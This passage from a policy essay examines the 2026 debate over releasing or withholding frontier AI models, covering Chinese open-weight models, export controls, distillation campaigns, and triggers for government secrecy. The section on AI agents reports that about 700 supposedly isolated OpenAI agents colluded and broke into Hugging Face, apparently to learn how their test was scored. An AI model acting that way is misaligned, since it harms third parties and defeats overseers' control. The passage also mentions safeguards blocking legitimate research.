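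A commenter on Nardo's essay added that most safety researchers will probably be outsiders when their work matters most. Only one company can lead, so safety staff at every other lab will be outsiders too. Even the leading lab may restrict its best model to a small group of its employees.

Events in autumn 2026 gave some support to the worry about public understanding. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. Lifland and colleagues brought their forecasts forward only in November, and their biggest single reason was METR's report, which also covered internal models.

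But METR told the public about the speedup without anyone releasing the internal models, so disclosure can provide some of the warning that release would. It cannot help outsiders do their own research faster, and Anthropic's redactions limited even the warning. And according to the essay, people learn what a model can really do only when many of them use it.

Releasing a model does not put outsiders on equal terms with the labs either. Several researchers told Nardo that Fable's safeguards had blocked legitimate work, including simple questions about an academic argument. Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, guesses that labs run their AI with about 10,000 times as much computing power as outsiders do.

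*Beware delaying public deployment* proposes reversing the usual order for models close to automating AI research, so that labs release them before using them for that research. This would remove the insiders' head start, but it would also give every competitor the model on the first day. Limiting internal use is less drastic and would slow the growth of U(t), so any given delay would give insiders a smaller advantage.

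### Misuse, defenders and rivals

The author accepts that delay probably reduces the immediate danger from the first models that could help someone cause a catastrophe, but does not think Mythos was such a model. The effect over several years is less clear, because people learn about a model's risks by using it, and a sudden jump after a long delay could leave society less prepared than a series of small steps would. Attackers probably have a bigger advantage over defenders in biology than in hacking, which favours delay. But a lab can also refuse dangerous biology questions without hindering defenders, whereas software attackers and defenders often need to ask the same questions.

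Defenders can use a delay to prepare, which is why Anthropic gave its Glasswing partners Mythos Preview early. *Beware delaying public deployment* tentatively argues that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it. That seems too strict. At the growth rates in the simple model and the staff surveys, a 15-week delay made insiders between 1.2 and 1.8 times as fast as outsiders, a fairly small disadvantage to accept in exchange for repairing widely used software. If Nardo's table is right, the same delay in 2029 would put outsiders much further behind, unless better AI also let defenders finish their repairs sooner.

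A lab or government could instead keep a permanent gap, so that defenders always have better AI than attackers. The author thinks this is possible but would be expensive and take unusual discipline. If the gap closed suddenly, attackers would get several generations' worth of improvement at once.

Nardo thinks the biggest drawback of release is plausibly that it helps other AI developers, who can use a public model for their own research or distil it. Nardo's table shows how much a government might gain by denying rivals that help. In February 2029, a lab six months behind the leader has a model of its own that gives an uplift of 3.3. If the leader sold its best model immediately, the rival could get an uplift of 84 by buying access. After a three-month delay it could get only 9, and after six months or more it could buy nothing better than its own model. So the faster uplift grows, the stronger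 the case for delay looks to an official worried about rivals, and the more the same delay holds back outside safety researchers.

Labs could try to separate the two groups by filtering what customers do or by choosing their customers. Anthropic has tried the first approach with its filter on frontier AI research, but one researcher reported that Fable refused anything involving pretraining, the first stage of training a model, even for toy models. Another researcher did similar small-scale work without trouble, using about two million tokens (the word fragments that models process).

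Nardo favours giving access to selected customers, including safety researchers and auditors, even if the public and competing labs have to wait. The other essay argues that such limited access misses most of the benefits of release. Limited access would still help the people trying to make AI safer, but they cannot get it just by improving their security. Nardo notes that Anthropic chose its Glasswing partners because they ran critical systems, so a safety group that didn't run any would not have got Mythos, however good its security.

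## China: openly released models and controls on people and companies

China's leading labs publish the weights of their flagship models, so outsiders who cannot buy an American lab's newest model can still download a Chinese one. The Chinese government has encouraged these releases, but it has also blocked the sale of an AI company to Meta and reportedly limited some researchers' travel. In October 2026, it proposed export controls on the strongest models.

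### Why Chinese labs publish their weights

Chinese labs release their models openly partly because they are short of chips. Webster points out in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (2026) that a lab with few advanced chips struggles to serve many users while training its next model. If it publishes the weights, other companies can run the model on their own computers. Openness also brings a start-up attention, which helps it attract investors and staff, and people who use Alibaba's open Qwen models may later buy its cloud services. BOFIT (2026), a research institute at the Bank of Finland, found that many Chinese developers keep their models open to gain users.

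Moonshot AI, a Beijing start-up, announced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. K3 was the largest open-weight model at the time, with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up its weights), compared with 1.6 trillion for DeepSeek's V4. Moonshot also published a technical report and three of the tools it had used in training, according to Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, so it disclosed some of its methods as well as the model.

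Moonshot kept one commercial right over K3. Under the licence terms that Willison (2026) quotes, a business that sells access to the model needs a separate agreement with Moonshot once its revenue passes $20 million in any 12 months. On the day the weights came out, seven providers were already offering K3 through OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models. With the weights public, nobody could withdraw K3 by sending a letter to one company, as the US government did with Fable 5.

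The Chinese state also gains from open models, which put Chinese technology into businesses around the world and undercut American labs' prices. Beijing's city authorities promoted K3 in *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). On 17 July President Xi Jinping told a conference in Shanghai that "we must … encourage open source and openness, cooperation and sharing".

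Webster warns against reading too much into that line. The phrase "open source and openness" comes from a 2017 government plan that predates today's language models, and Xi's next point was about keeping AI secure and controllable. Webster concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them. The government could have stopped the release of DeepSeek V4, K3 or GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese lab Z.ai, so it evidently did not consider them an unacceptable risk. This inference is reasonable, but it assumes officials had examined the models closely.

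Webster doubts some observers' prediction that the Communist Party will end open releases once dissidents can use strong models against it. People who want to reach a large Chinese audience online have to get past identity checks and surveillance, whatever model they use, and running the best models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware. He thinks a threat of cyberattacks on Chinese interests is more likely to change officials' minds.

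### Controls on staff and on the sale of companies

The evidence of travel limits comes from two press reports that rely on unnamed sources. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that Chinese authorities had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States, partly for fear that they would reveal confidential information about China's progress. The Information reported in March that DeepSeek's owner was holding some employees' passports.

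If the reports are right, these travel limits guard against staff taking knowledge of training methods abroad. But a lab that publishes its weights and a technical report has already revealed much of what its staff know, so the limits would mainly protect work it has not yet published. They could also serve other purposes, such as keeping foreign companies from hiring the staff or keeping researchers out of reach of American police. The limits are therefore weaker evidence of a policy of secrecy than they first appear.

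In April 2026, China's economic planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, blocked Meta's purchase of the company behind Manus, an AI agent. A Chinese team had launched Manus in March 2025, and the company later moved its headquarters to Singapore. Meta announced in December 2025 that it was buying the company. The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Chinese authorities had barred two of the founders from leaving the country while the deal was under review.

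According to Agentic Phenomenology's *China AI · 2026-05-02* (2026), an unsigned news digest, the agency reasoned that the team had developed the core technology in China, that the product processed large amounts of user data, and that the company had not finished separating its Singapore headquarters from its Chinese affiliates. The agency reportedly cited rules on foreign investment, technology exports and data exports, which would explain how Beijing could claim authority over a company based in Singapore. Because the digest is unsigned, it is weak evidence for these details.

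Beijing was keeping a successful team and its know-how out of American ownership. It was not protecting the weights of a frontier model, since Manus ran largely on other companies' models. Manus could still sell its product abroad, so the decision restricted ownership but not diffusion. Washington has not had to consider this combination because nobody is proposing to sell OpenAI or Anthropic to a Chinese company.

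### The October 2026 export proposal

In July 2026 the press reported that officials were considering limits on the models themselves. In one report, which OODA Loop summarises in *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips*, two people involved in the discussions said the Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreigners' downloads of model weights, while still letting customers abroad use the models. Reuters reported talks about broader possible limits on overseas access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

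The first official step came on 16 October and was milder than what either report described. In Announcement No. 48 (2026), MOFCOM and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, to China's list of banned and restricted exports. Exporting a restricted technology requires a licence. The public had until 15 November to comment. A temporary rule took effect immediately and lasts until the final list takes effect. It requires companies to register before they transfer ownership of a listed technology abroad, license it for use there, or let a foreign owner take control of the business that holds it. The last requirement would let officials learn of a deal like the Manus purchase in advance.

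The proposed restrictions would apply to models with more than 2 trillion parameters, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). K3 is above that threshold and DeepSeek V4 is below it, but the controls would not cover anything already public. A larger successor to K3 would need a licence. The ministry's spokesperson said that licences for open-source releases would be automatic, so companies could in practice export as soon as they had filed. Letting foreigners use a restricted model through an app, website or programming interface would not count as an export. Installing the model on servers abroad would count, though a Chinese company using its own overseas cloud could also get an automatic licence.

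Under the draft, a Chinese lab could find it easier to give a model to the whole world than to install it privately for one foreign bank. The draft therefore makes more sense as a way to learn what is leaving the country and keep the option to stop it than as an attempt to keep the model's abilities from foreigners. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), an opinion column by Catherine Thorbecke, similarly argues that Beijing is making clear that it can close off the outflow but is not doing so.

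The first test supports this view. On 22 October, six days after the registration rule took effect, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them abroad (*China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026)). The announcement is close to an official statement but is not a published government decision.

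China would ban some AI exports outright. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) lists among them the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, and of agents that serve critical infrastructure, defence or central government work. The ministry's spokesperson also named AI-driven generation of malicious code as a banned export and AI-assisted discovery of software flaws as a restricted one. A general model as strong as Mythos could do both. The spokesperson did not explain whether officials would treat the weights of such a model as open-source software, which gets an automatic licence, or as a banned technology. A Chinese lab would need to know this before publishing such a model.

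The Chinese and American measures restrict different things:

| Activity | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Foreigners using a model online | Needed a licence for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 | Exempt under the October draft |
| Publishing a model's weights | The AI Action Plan leaves the decision to the developer | Automatic licence for the largest models under the draft |
| Installing closed weights abroad | A January 2025 rule was still in law in May 2026, but officials were not enforcing it | Licence needed for the largest models under the draft |
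| Lab staff | Foreign staff at Anthropic lost two models for up to 18 days | Press reports of travel limits on Chinese researchers |

The official reasons for the draft resemble those for the American order against Anthropic. The ministry's spokesperson cited attacks on critical infrastructure, misuse by hostile groups and keeping AI under human control, but did not mention models that speed up AI research. The draft also has the same gap as the American review of new models, because a Chinese lab would not have to register its best model if it used it only for in-house research.

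### Official warnings about loss of control

China's public language on AI risk became stronger in November. On 3 November the planning agency promised faster AI legislation and safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). The same month *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory journal, published *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026). The essay warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints and that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet.

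The reported points of the plan concern legislation and standards, and those of the essay concern dangers. None of these points is a limit on releasing models. Standards for a system's whole life cycle would have to cover its release, so a regulator could use them to delay the release. But a lab can also meet a safety standard and then publish the model's weights.

Fear of losing control of AI could push Beijing toward more secrecy or less. Open-weight models cannot be recalled if they turn out to be dangerous, which is a reason to stop releasing them. But if the danger comes from what labs do with their models internally, both Chinese officials and foreign governments would want to know more about those models. In September 2026, China and the United States set up a dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents with advanced AI, according to AsiaOne. Neither country can fully use such a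 channel while hiding what its labs have built.

### What Chinese openness does to the American case for secrecy

Withholding an American model keeps its abilities from outsiders only until they can get an equally good model elsewhere. If Chinese labs published equally good models as soon as they caught up, holding an American model back for a year would keep its abilities from outsiders for about three months on the estimate cited to Reuters, or eight months on IFP's. For the rest of the year, holding it back would only reduce the lab's sales. A 30-day review would keep the model's abilities from outsiders for the full 30 days on either estimate.

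The lead also varies by skill. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute and CAISI, its American counterpart, tested K3's hacking ability before Moonshot published the weights. K3 could attack small, poorly defended company networks on its own if someone told it to and gave it a way in. But The Decoder reported that neither K3 nor GLM-5.2 achieved a full exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the leading American models managed 20. This counts against the claim Axios had reported a few weeks earlier that Chinese systems were as good as the best American ones at cybersecurity.

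Openly released Chinese models therefore weakened some American restrictions more than others. On Anthropic's evidence, withdrawing Fable 5 gained very little, because the open model Kimi K2.7 could already do what Amazon had reported. By contrast, holding back the full hacking ability of Mythos 5 denied attackers an ability they could not download. That advantage may not last, because the British institute found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models had shrunk this year, in a study summarised in *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026).

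The comparison is harder for automated research. According to Fortune, Moonshot advertises K3 for long software-engineering jobs with little human oversight, and much AI research is work of this kind. But coding skill does not show how much a model speeds up a whole lab. If Nardo's forecast is right, the argument that "they can get it anyway" will weaken as AI research accelerates, because an open model from a rival six months behind will become a much poorer substitute for the leader's model.

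If Chinese labs stopped publishing, the American case for secrecy would be stronger. Foreign customers who could not get an American model would have fewer alternatives, so American officials would worry less about driving them to Chinese suppliers. Officials also could no longer download and test new Chinese models, which is their best way to judge Chinese progress. They would depend on spies and on whatever Chinese labs let customers use online, and some would assume the worst, as the US-China Commission did about Chinese quantum computing.

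American secrecy has less predictable effects on China. When Washington cut off Fable, Chinese open models became more attractive to foreign buyers, which gave Beijing a reason to keep them open. But AsiaOne also reports that Mythos worried Beijing and led Chinese companies to try to build their own versions. A Chinese lab that succeeded could use its model to attack American systems, or to repair Chinese ones before anyone else had the model, and either use would be a reason to keep the weights private for a while. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reported that policy analysts thought regulation might soon change because Chinese models were catching up so quickly.

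Outsiders cannot tell how far Chinese labs' internal models are ahead of the ones they publish. The July Reuters report implies that officials thought some unreleased models were worth protecting, but gives no measure of those models' capabilities. Moonshot published K3's weights 11 days after announcing the model. If a lab later took six months, foreigners would notice the delay but might not learn whether the company had chosen to wait, officials had asked it to, or it had too few chips to finish the work.

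## Events that could move governments from spreading AI to keeping it secret

American officials restricted models in 2026 mostly in reaction to events, before they had settled any general rules. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* suggests this may continue, with state control growing "less through legislation and more through ad hoc crisis response". If so, the kind of event that comes next matters a lot. A theft would make officials worry about a lab's security, while an accident inside a lab would make them worry about how little the lab had told them.

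### A jump in hacking or biological ability

Officials who see a model as a weapon will want to control who has it. The Cairo Review essay cites reports from early June 2026 that the NSA was using Anthropic's Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. If the reports are right, the government had a reason of its own to keep Mythos off general sale, because a hacking tool is less useful once its targets can use it to repair their systems.

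Mythos is also the closest real example of such an event, and it led to limited secrecy. Anthropic restricted the model to selected partners from April, and in June the government's export order took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 off the market for up to 18 days. Labs' discoveries in cryptography later led the NSA to ask for a pause in research. None of the other triggers has yet led to restrictions this strong.

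By withholding such a model, Anthropic conceded that some models need limits, which leaves open whether the company or the government should set them. The Cairo Review essay goes too far when it argues that a lab which withholds one has "conceded the central premise behind state control".

A jump in AI's biological ability could justify longer restrictions than a jump in its hacking ability, because developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer than repairing software. IFP notes that today's models can design working viral genomes and beat human virologists at troubleshooting laboratory work. So far AI labs have mainly responded by filtering dangerous questions, and no government has publicly ordered a model withdrawn for this reason.

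*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) describes ten exercises RAND ran to test how officials might react to a disaster. The 119 participants included senior officials and subject experts. In the scenario, someone accidentally released an AI-generated virus that caused a pandemic, while states and other groups raced to get similar weapons. Participants debated whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people likely to misuse them. The capability they most wanted was better disease surveillance and early warning. But the pandemic had already begun when they had to decide, so restricting the model would have done less good than restricting it earlier.

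### Theft of a model's weights

Once a rival has stolen a model, taking it off the market gains little. Officials would try to protect the next one, so a theft is more likely to lead to a security mandate than to a ban on sales. But a lab would find it hard to serve ordinary customers at the highest security levels, so the public might still wait longer for new models.

The closest public cases are much smaller. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece written before the July 2025 AI Action Plan, describes two. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messaging system, exposing details of how the company designed its AI. In 2024 US prosecutors charged a former Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets. Neither case is reported to have involved the weights of a frontier model.

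The government responded to the Google case with a prosecution. Its June 2026 national security memorandum, NSPM-11, offered labs help with security but did not require them to accept it.

The Cipher Brief piece also argues that officials need to know more about labs' internal models, including those a lab does not plan to release. It warns that otherwise Chinese hackers might understand America's best models better than U.S. national security leaders do. Fear of theft can therefore lead labs to share more with the government while telling the public less.

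The public might never learn that a theft had triggered a change in policy. A thief who copies a model's weights leaves the originals in place, so the lab may not notice. An intelligence agency that does notice may want to hide how it found out.

### Copying a model through its answers

Labs reported much larger copying campaigns in 2026. In February, Anthropic accused three Chinese labs, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of having over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's AI lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges since April (Constantin, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*, 2026).

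Anthropic later attributed over 151 million exchanges between May and July to Alibaba, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models*. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts, or about 850 per account. These are Anthropic's own counts, and some of the increase may come from better detection. The counts also don't measure how much the copiers learned.

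Copying a model gives officials a more direct reason to limit sales than theft does, because the copying is done through the product itself. Kimi K3 is the best example. About a week after Moonshot announced K3 in July, Michael Kratsios, a White House technology official, accused the company of distilling Fable 5 on a large scale (Chow, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*, 2026). Fable had been on sale for only about 18 days before the announcement, three in June and 15 in July, so its answers could have shaped only the last stages of K3's training. If Moonshot still learned a lot from them, withholding Fable for longer would have denied it that help, while a 30-day review would only have postponed the copying.

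The government instead responded with publicity and advice. In September the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published a joint advisory on the large-scale copying of American models. It named six Chinese companies and dozens of the models. The agencies concluded that copying was the core of these companies' AI development and that the Chinese government probably knew about it. They advised labs to look for suspicious accounts, share information and subtly alter the answers their models gave suspected copiers. Delaying releases was not among their three main recommendations.

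The agencies were careless about dates in at least one place in the advisory. It lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train its R1 and V3 models, but OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, months after R1 came out. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but they do not say so.

Chinese commentators dispute the motive for the accusations. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who called the claims a "kick away the ladder" tactic and noted that distillation is common in the industry. Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method but objects to companies using it on Claude without permission.

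Officials can leave models on sale if the labs' defences work. There is some evidence that they do. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that the crackdown threatened to hold back Chinese labs. If the defences fail, the obvious next step is to check customers' identities and sell the strongest models only to approved ones. Altering answers can also harm honest customers, because those the lab wrongly suspects would get worse answers without knowing why.

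### An accident caused by AI agents

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another and about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how OpenAI was scoring the test.

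Restricting the release of these models would not have prevented the attack, because they were unreleased, though an official might still conclude that such models belong in a sealed facility. In Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, says, "External deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm." Some evaluators therefore want outsiders to test models during training. Axios found that some testers were instead getting less time, days rather than weeks, and that all of them depended on labs' goodwill for access.

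The break-in mostly led to more openness. Outside investigators published their findings, and OpenAI paused part of its frontier development. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute then disclosed similar but less serious incidents, according to IFP, which wants Congress to require incident reports. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). The federal government did not announce any order to keep the models secret.

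The lawsuit could make some of OpenAI's internal records public, since a court can order the company to hand them over. But a lab that expects lawsuits has a reason to say less about its next accident, which is an argument for requiring labs to report accidents.

A deadlier accident might provoke a harsher response. IFP worries that a frightened public would support badly designed measures, such as a broad ban on new data centres. Such a ban would slow AI development but would not make it more secret.

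### Evidence that one lab's research is accelerating

If officials believed that a model was multiplying a lab's research speed, they would see each sale of it as help for rivals. Of all the triggers, this belief would give them the strongest reason to keep a model inside a lab for a long time, even if the model were harmless in ordinary use.

The closest event is METR's October 2026 finding, published with Anthropic's redactions, that the company's pace had roughly doubled. There is no public sign that officials restricted a model because of it. The lab employees who wrote to the government in July asked for a way to slow automated research, not for secrecy.

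The official response may have been weak partly because a faster pace is hard to see. METR's estimate is uncertain, and the lab holds most of the data. Officials can understand the hacking of a company much more easily than a disputed trend.

The Cairo Review essay lists autonomous research among the events that could bring tighter control. It also lists "loss of visibility", in which officials learn too late about a training run or a jump in ability. The two could easily happen together. If officials discovered that a lab had spent six months doing research at ten times the normal speed without telling them, they would probably first demand inspectors and regular reports. After seeing the model, they might then decide to keep it secret from everyone else.

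### A rival's lead or a military crisis

Secrecy is most attractive when a rival is close behind. If China were well ahead, it would have little to learn from American models, and the US government would mainly want to speed up its own labs.

The release of Moonshot's K3 is the closest example of such an event, although it narrowed the American lead without ending it. Fedasiuk (2026), in *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, wrote that the release had compressed a year of policy debate into a single news cycle. The US government accused Moonshot of copying and, in November, tightened controls on chips. The Business Times reported that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it lost all its overseas computing power. Washington was trying to slow its rival by denying it chips, which left American labs free to keep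 selling their models.

No military crisis has yet tested whether the government would make frontier models secret. The nearest event is the Pentagon's threat in February 2026 to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude on its own terms. The Cairo Review essay predicts that once the armed forces depend on AI models, the state will demand guaranteed access to them and a right to override the companies. A lab could meet those demands and still sell to the public, but in a war the Pentagon might claim so much computing power that the lab had little left for other customers.

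### What officials and experts did in exercises

RAND has also run exercises about a rival's sudden progress. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions in which participants advised the president after learning that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) within 12 months. In the scenario, an American company then claimed to have reached AGI and asked for government support.

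Participants often recommended investment and looser energy rules. They also saw a chance to give labs access to sensitive or even classified data. This could indirectly lead to secrecy, because a lab would need staff with security clearances to handle the data and might not be allowed to sell a model trained on it. Participants who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back China's. Others worried most about safety and were willing to give up some of the lead in exchange for an understanding with Beijing.

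*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a game run in four two-hour sessions with a total of 50 players. Seventeen were current or former government officials, and the rest were analysts. They played the president's senior security advisers, responding to a cyberattack that had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. A week later in the game, they learned that AI agents acting on their own had carried out the attack.

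The players' advice depended heavily on whom they blamed. If China had attacked, they wanted an assertive response, including steps to pre-empt Chinese action around Taiwan. If the AI had acted alone, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. The same attack could therefore lead to more secrecy or to more sharing of information, and early mistakes about who was responsible could be hard to undo. They also noted that most AI expertise was in private companies, so the government might need their help to understand the attack.

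RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes sessions in Germany, the Netherlands and France, each with 15 to 20 senior officials. In the scenario, criminals were using FlowGPT, a fictional model whose developer had government backing. Acting against the developer meant admitting that the government had failed to supervise it. An open-weight model with the same abilities then appeared, and officials lost their leverage over the developer.

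The first part of that exercise is also relevant to the United States. According to the Cairo Review essay, in June President Trump expressed interest in the public owning shares in leading labs. A government with a stake in a lab would lose money if it stopped the lab's sales, and might find it embarrassing to call the lab's product dangerous.

Exercises like these are good at revealing what officials would need to know and where they would disagree. They cannot show how likely a crisis is, because the designers choose it. The players also get no calls from customers or donors, whereas three calls from technology executives and advisers may have helped to stop Trump's draft order in May. CIGI's *AI National Security Scenarios* reports on a full-day exercise with Canadian officials, academics and business people in spring 2025, and describes its findings as preliminary.

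### A forecast of government control

The most detailed forecast comes from a 2025 workshop by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development* reports the views of six professional forecasters and five experts on US AI policy. They assumed that by the end of 2035 someone in the United States would build an AI system that makes research on algorithms ten times as fast. They then estimated the chance that the first such system would come from a project led by the US government.

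Participants gave their own estimates, saw one another's reasons and data on 35 past American innovations, discussed them, and revised their estimates. The average was 34%, with forecasters averaging 28% and policy experts 40%.

| Form of government-led project | Average probability |
|---|---|
| Several labs in a government-led consortium | 14% |
| One private contractor | 9% |
| A government laboratory | 4% |
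| Nationalisation of a company partway through | 4% |
| Legal compulsion of a company | 3% |

Participants were very uncertain, with ranges that averaged 11% to 61%, and discussion hardly changed their minds. The estimate also depends heavily on the method. A tool that gave equal weight to five groups of past technologies produced 59%, while the forecast on the site Metaculus was a 13% chance that a government project would develop "transformative AI".

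Under the strict definition used, the government had to decide when to start and stop training, and had to acquire the finished model. None of the restrictions on releases in 2026 would count. Secrecy could come about without a government-led project, so 34% is not an estimate of the chance of secrecy.

Events since the workshop give reasons both to raise and to lower the forecast. Three participants thought a project more likely if China came close to matching American AI, which K3 arguably did. But four thought the government would be too slow if the system arrived within several years, and such an early arrival now looks more likely than it did in 2025. One participant also doubted that a tenfold research speedup would get officials' attention, which fits their quiet response to METR's findings.

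Eleven participants are enough to provide a good range of reasons but too few to estimate a probability precisely, especially as 15 of the 26 people invited did not take part. The ranking of the options is more informative than the total. Participants thought the government would prefer arrangements that kept private researchers working, and the Cairo Review essay makes the same prediction. It expects reporting first, then conditions on release, then classified work inside private labs, with a takeover only if those measures fail or there is a crisis.

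### The triggers compared

| Trigger | Nearest event | Actual response | Form of secrecy it makes more likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jump in hacking or biological ability | Mythos Preview in April 2026 and Fable 5 in June | Selected partners only, then an export order lasting up to 18 days | Access lists and short export orders; classification of particular findings |
| Theft of weights | Intrusion at OpenAI in 2023; trade-secrets charge against a former Google employee in 2024 | Prosecution in the Google case; later, voluntary help with security | Security mandate |
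| Copying through answers | Over 151 million exchanges attributed to Alibaba, May to July 2026 | Public accusations, detection and information sharing | Access lists based on customers' identities |
| Accident caused by AI agents | Break-in at Hugging Face by about 700 OpenAI agents in July 2026 | Outside investigation, partial pause, lawsuit and calls for reporting rules | Security mandate, though demands for openness are stronger |
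| Evidence of accelerating research | METR's October 2026 estimate that Anthropic's pace had doubled | Publication with company redactions; no known government restriction | Long release restrictions and classification of research |
| Rival's lead or military crisis | Kimi K3 in July 2026; no military test yet | Accusations of copying and tighter chip controls | Classified contracts or a government AI project |
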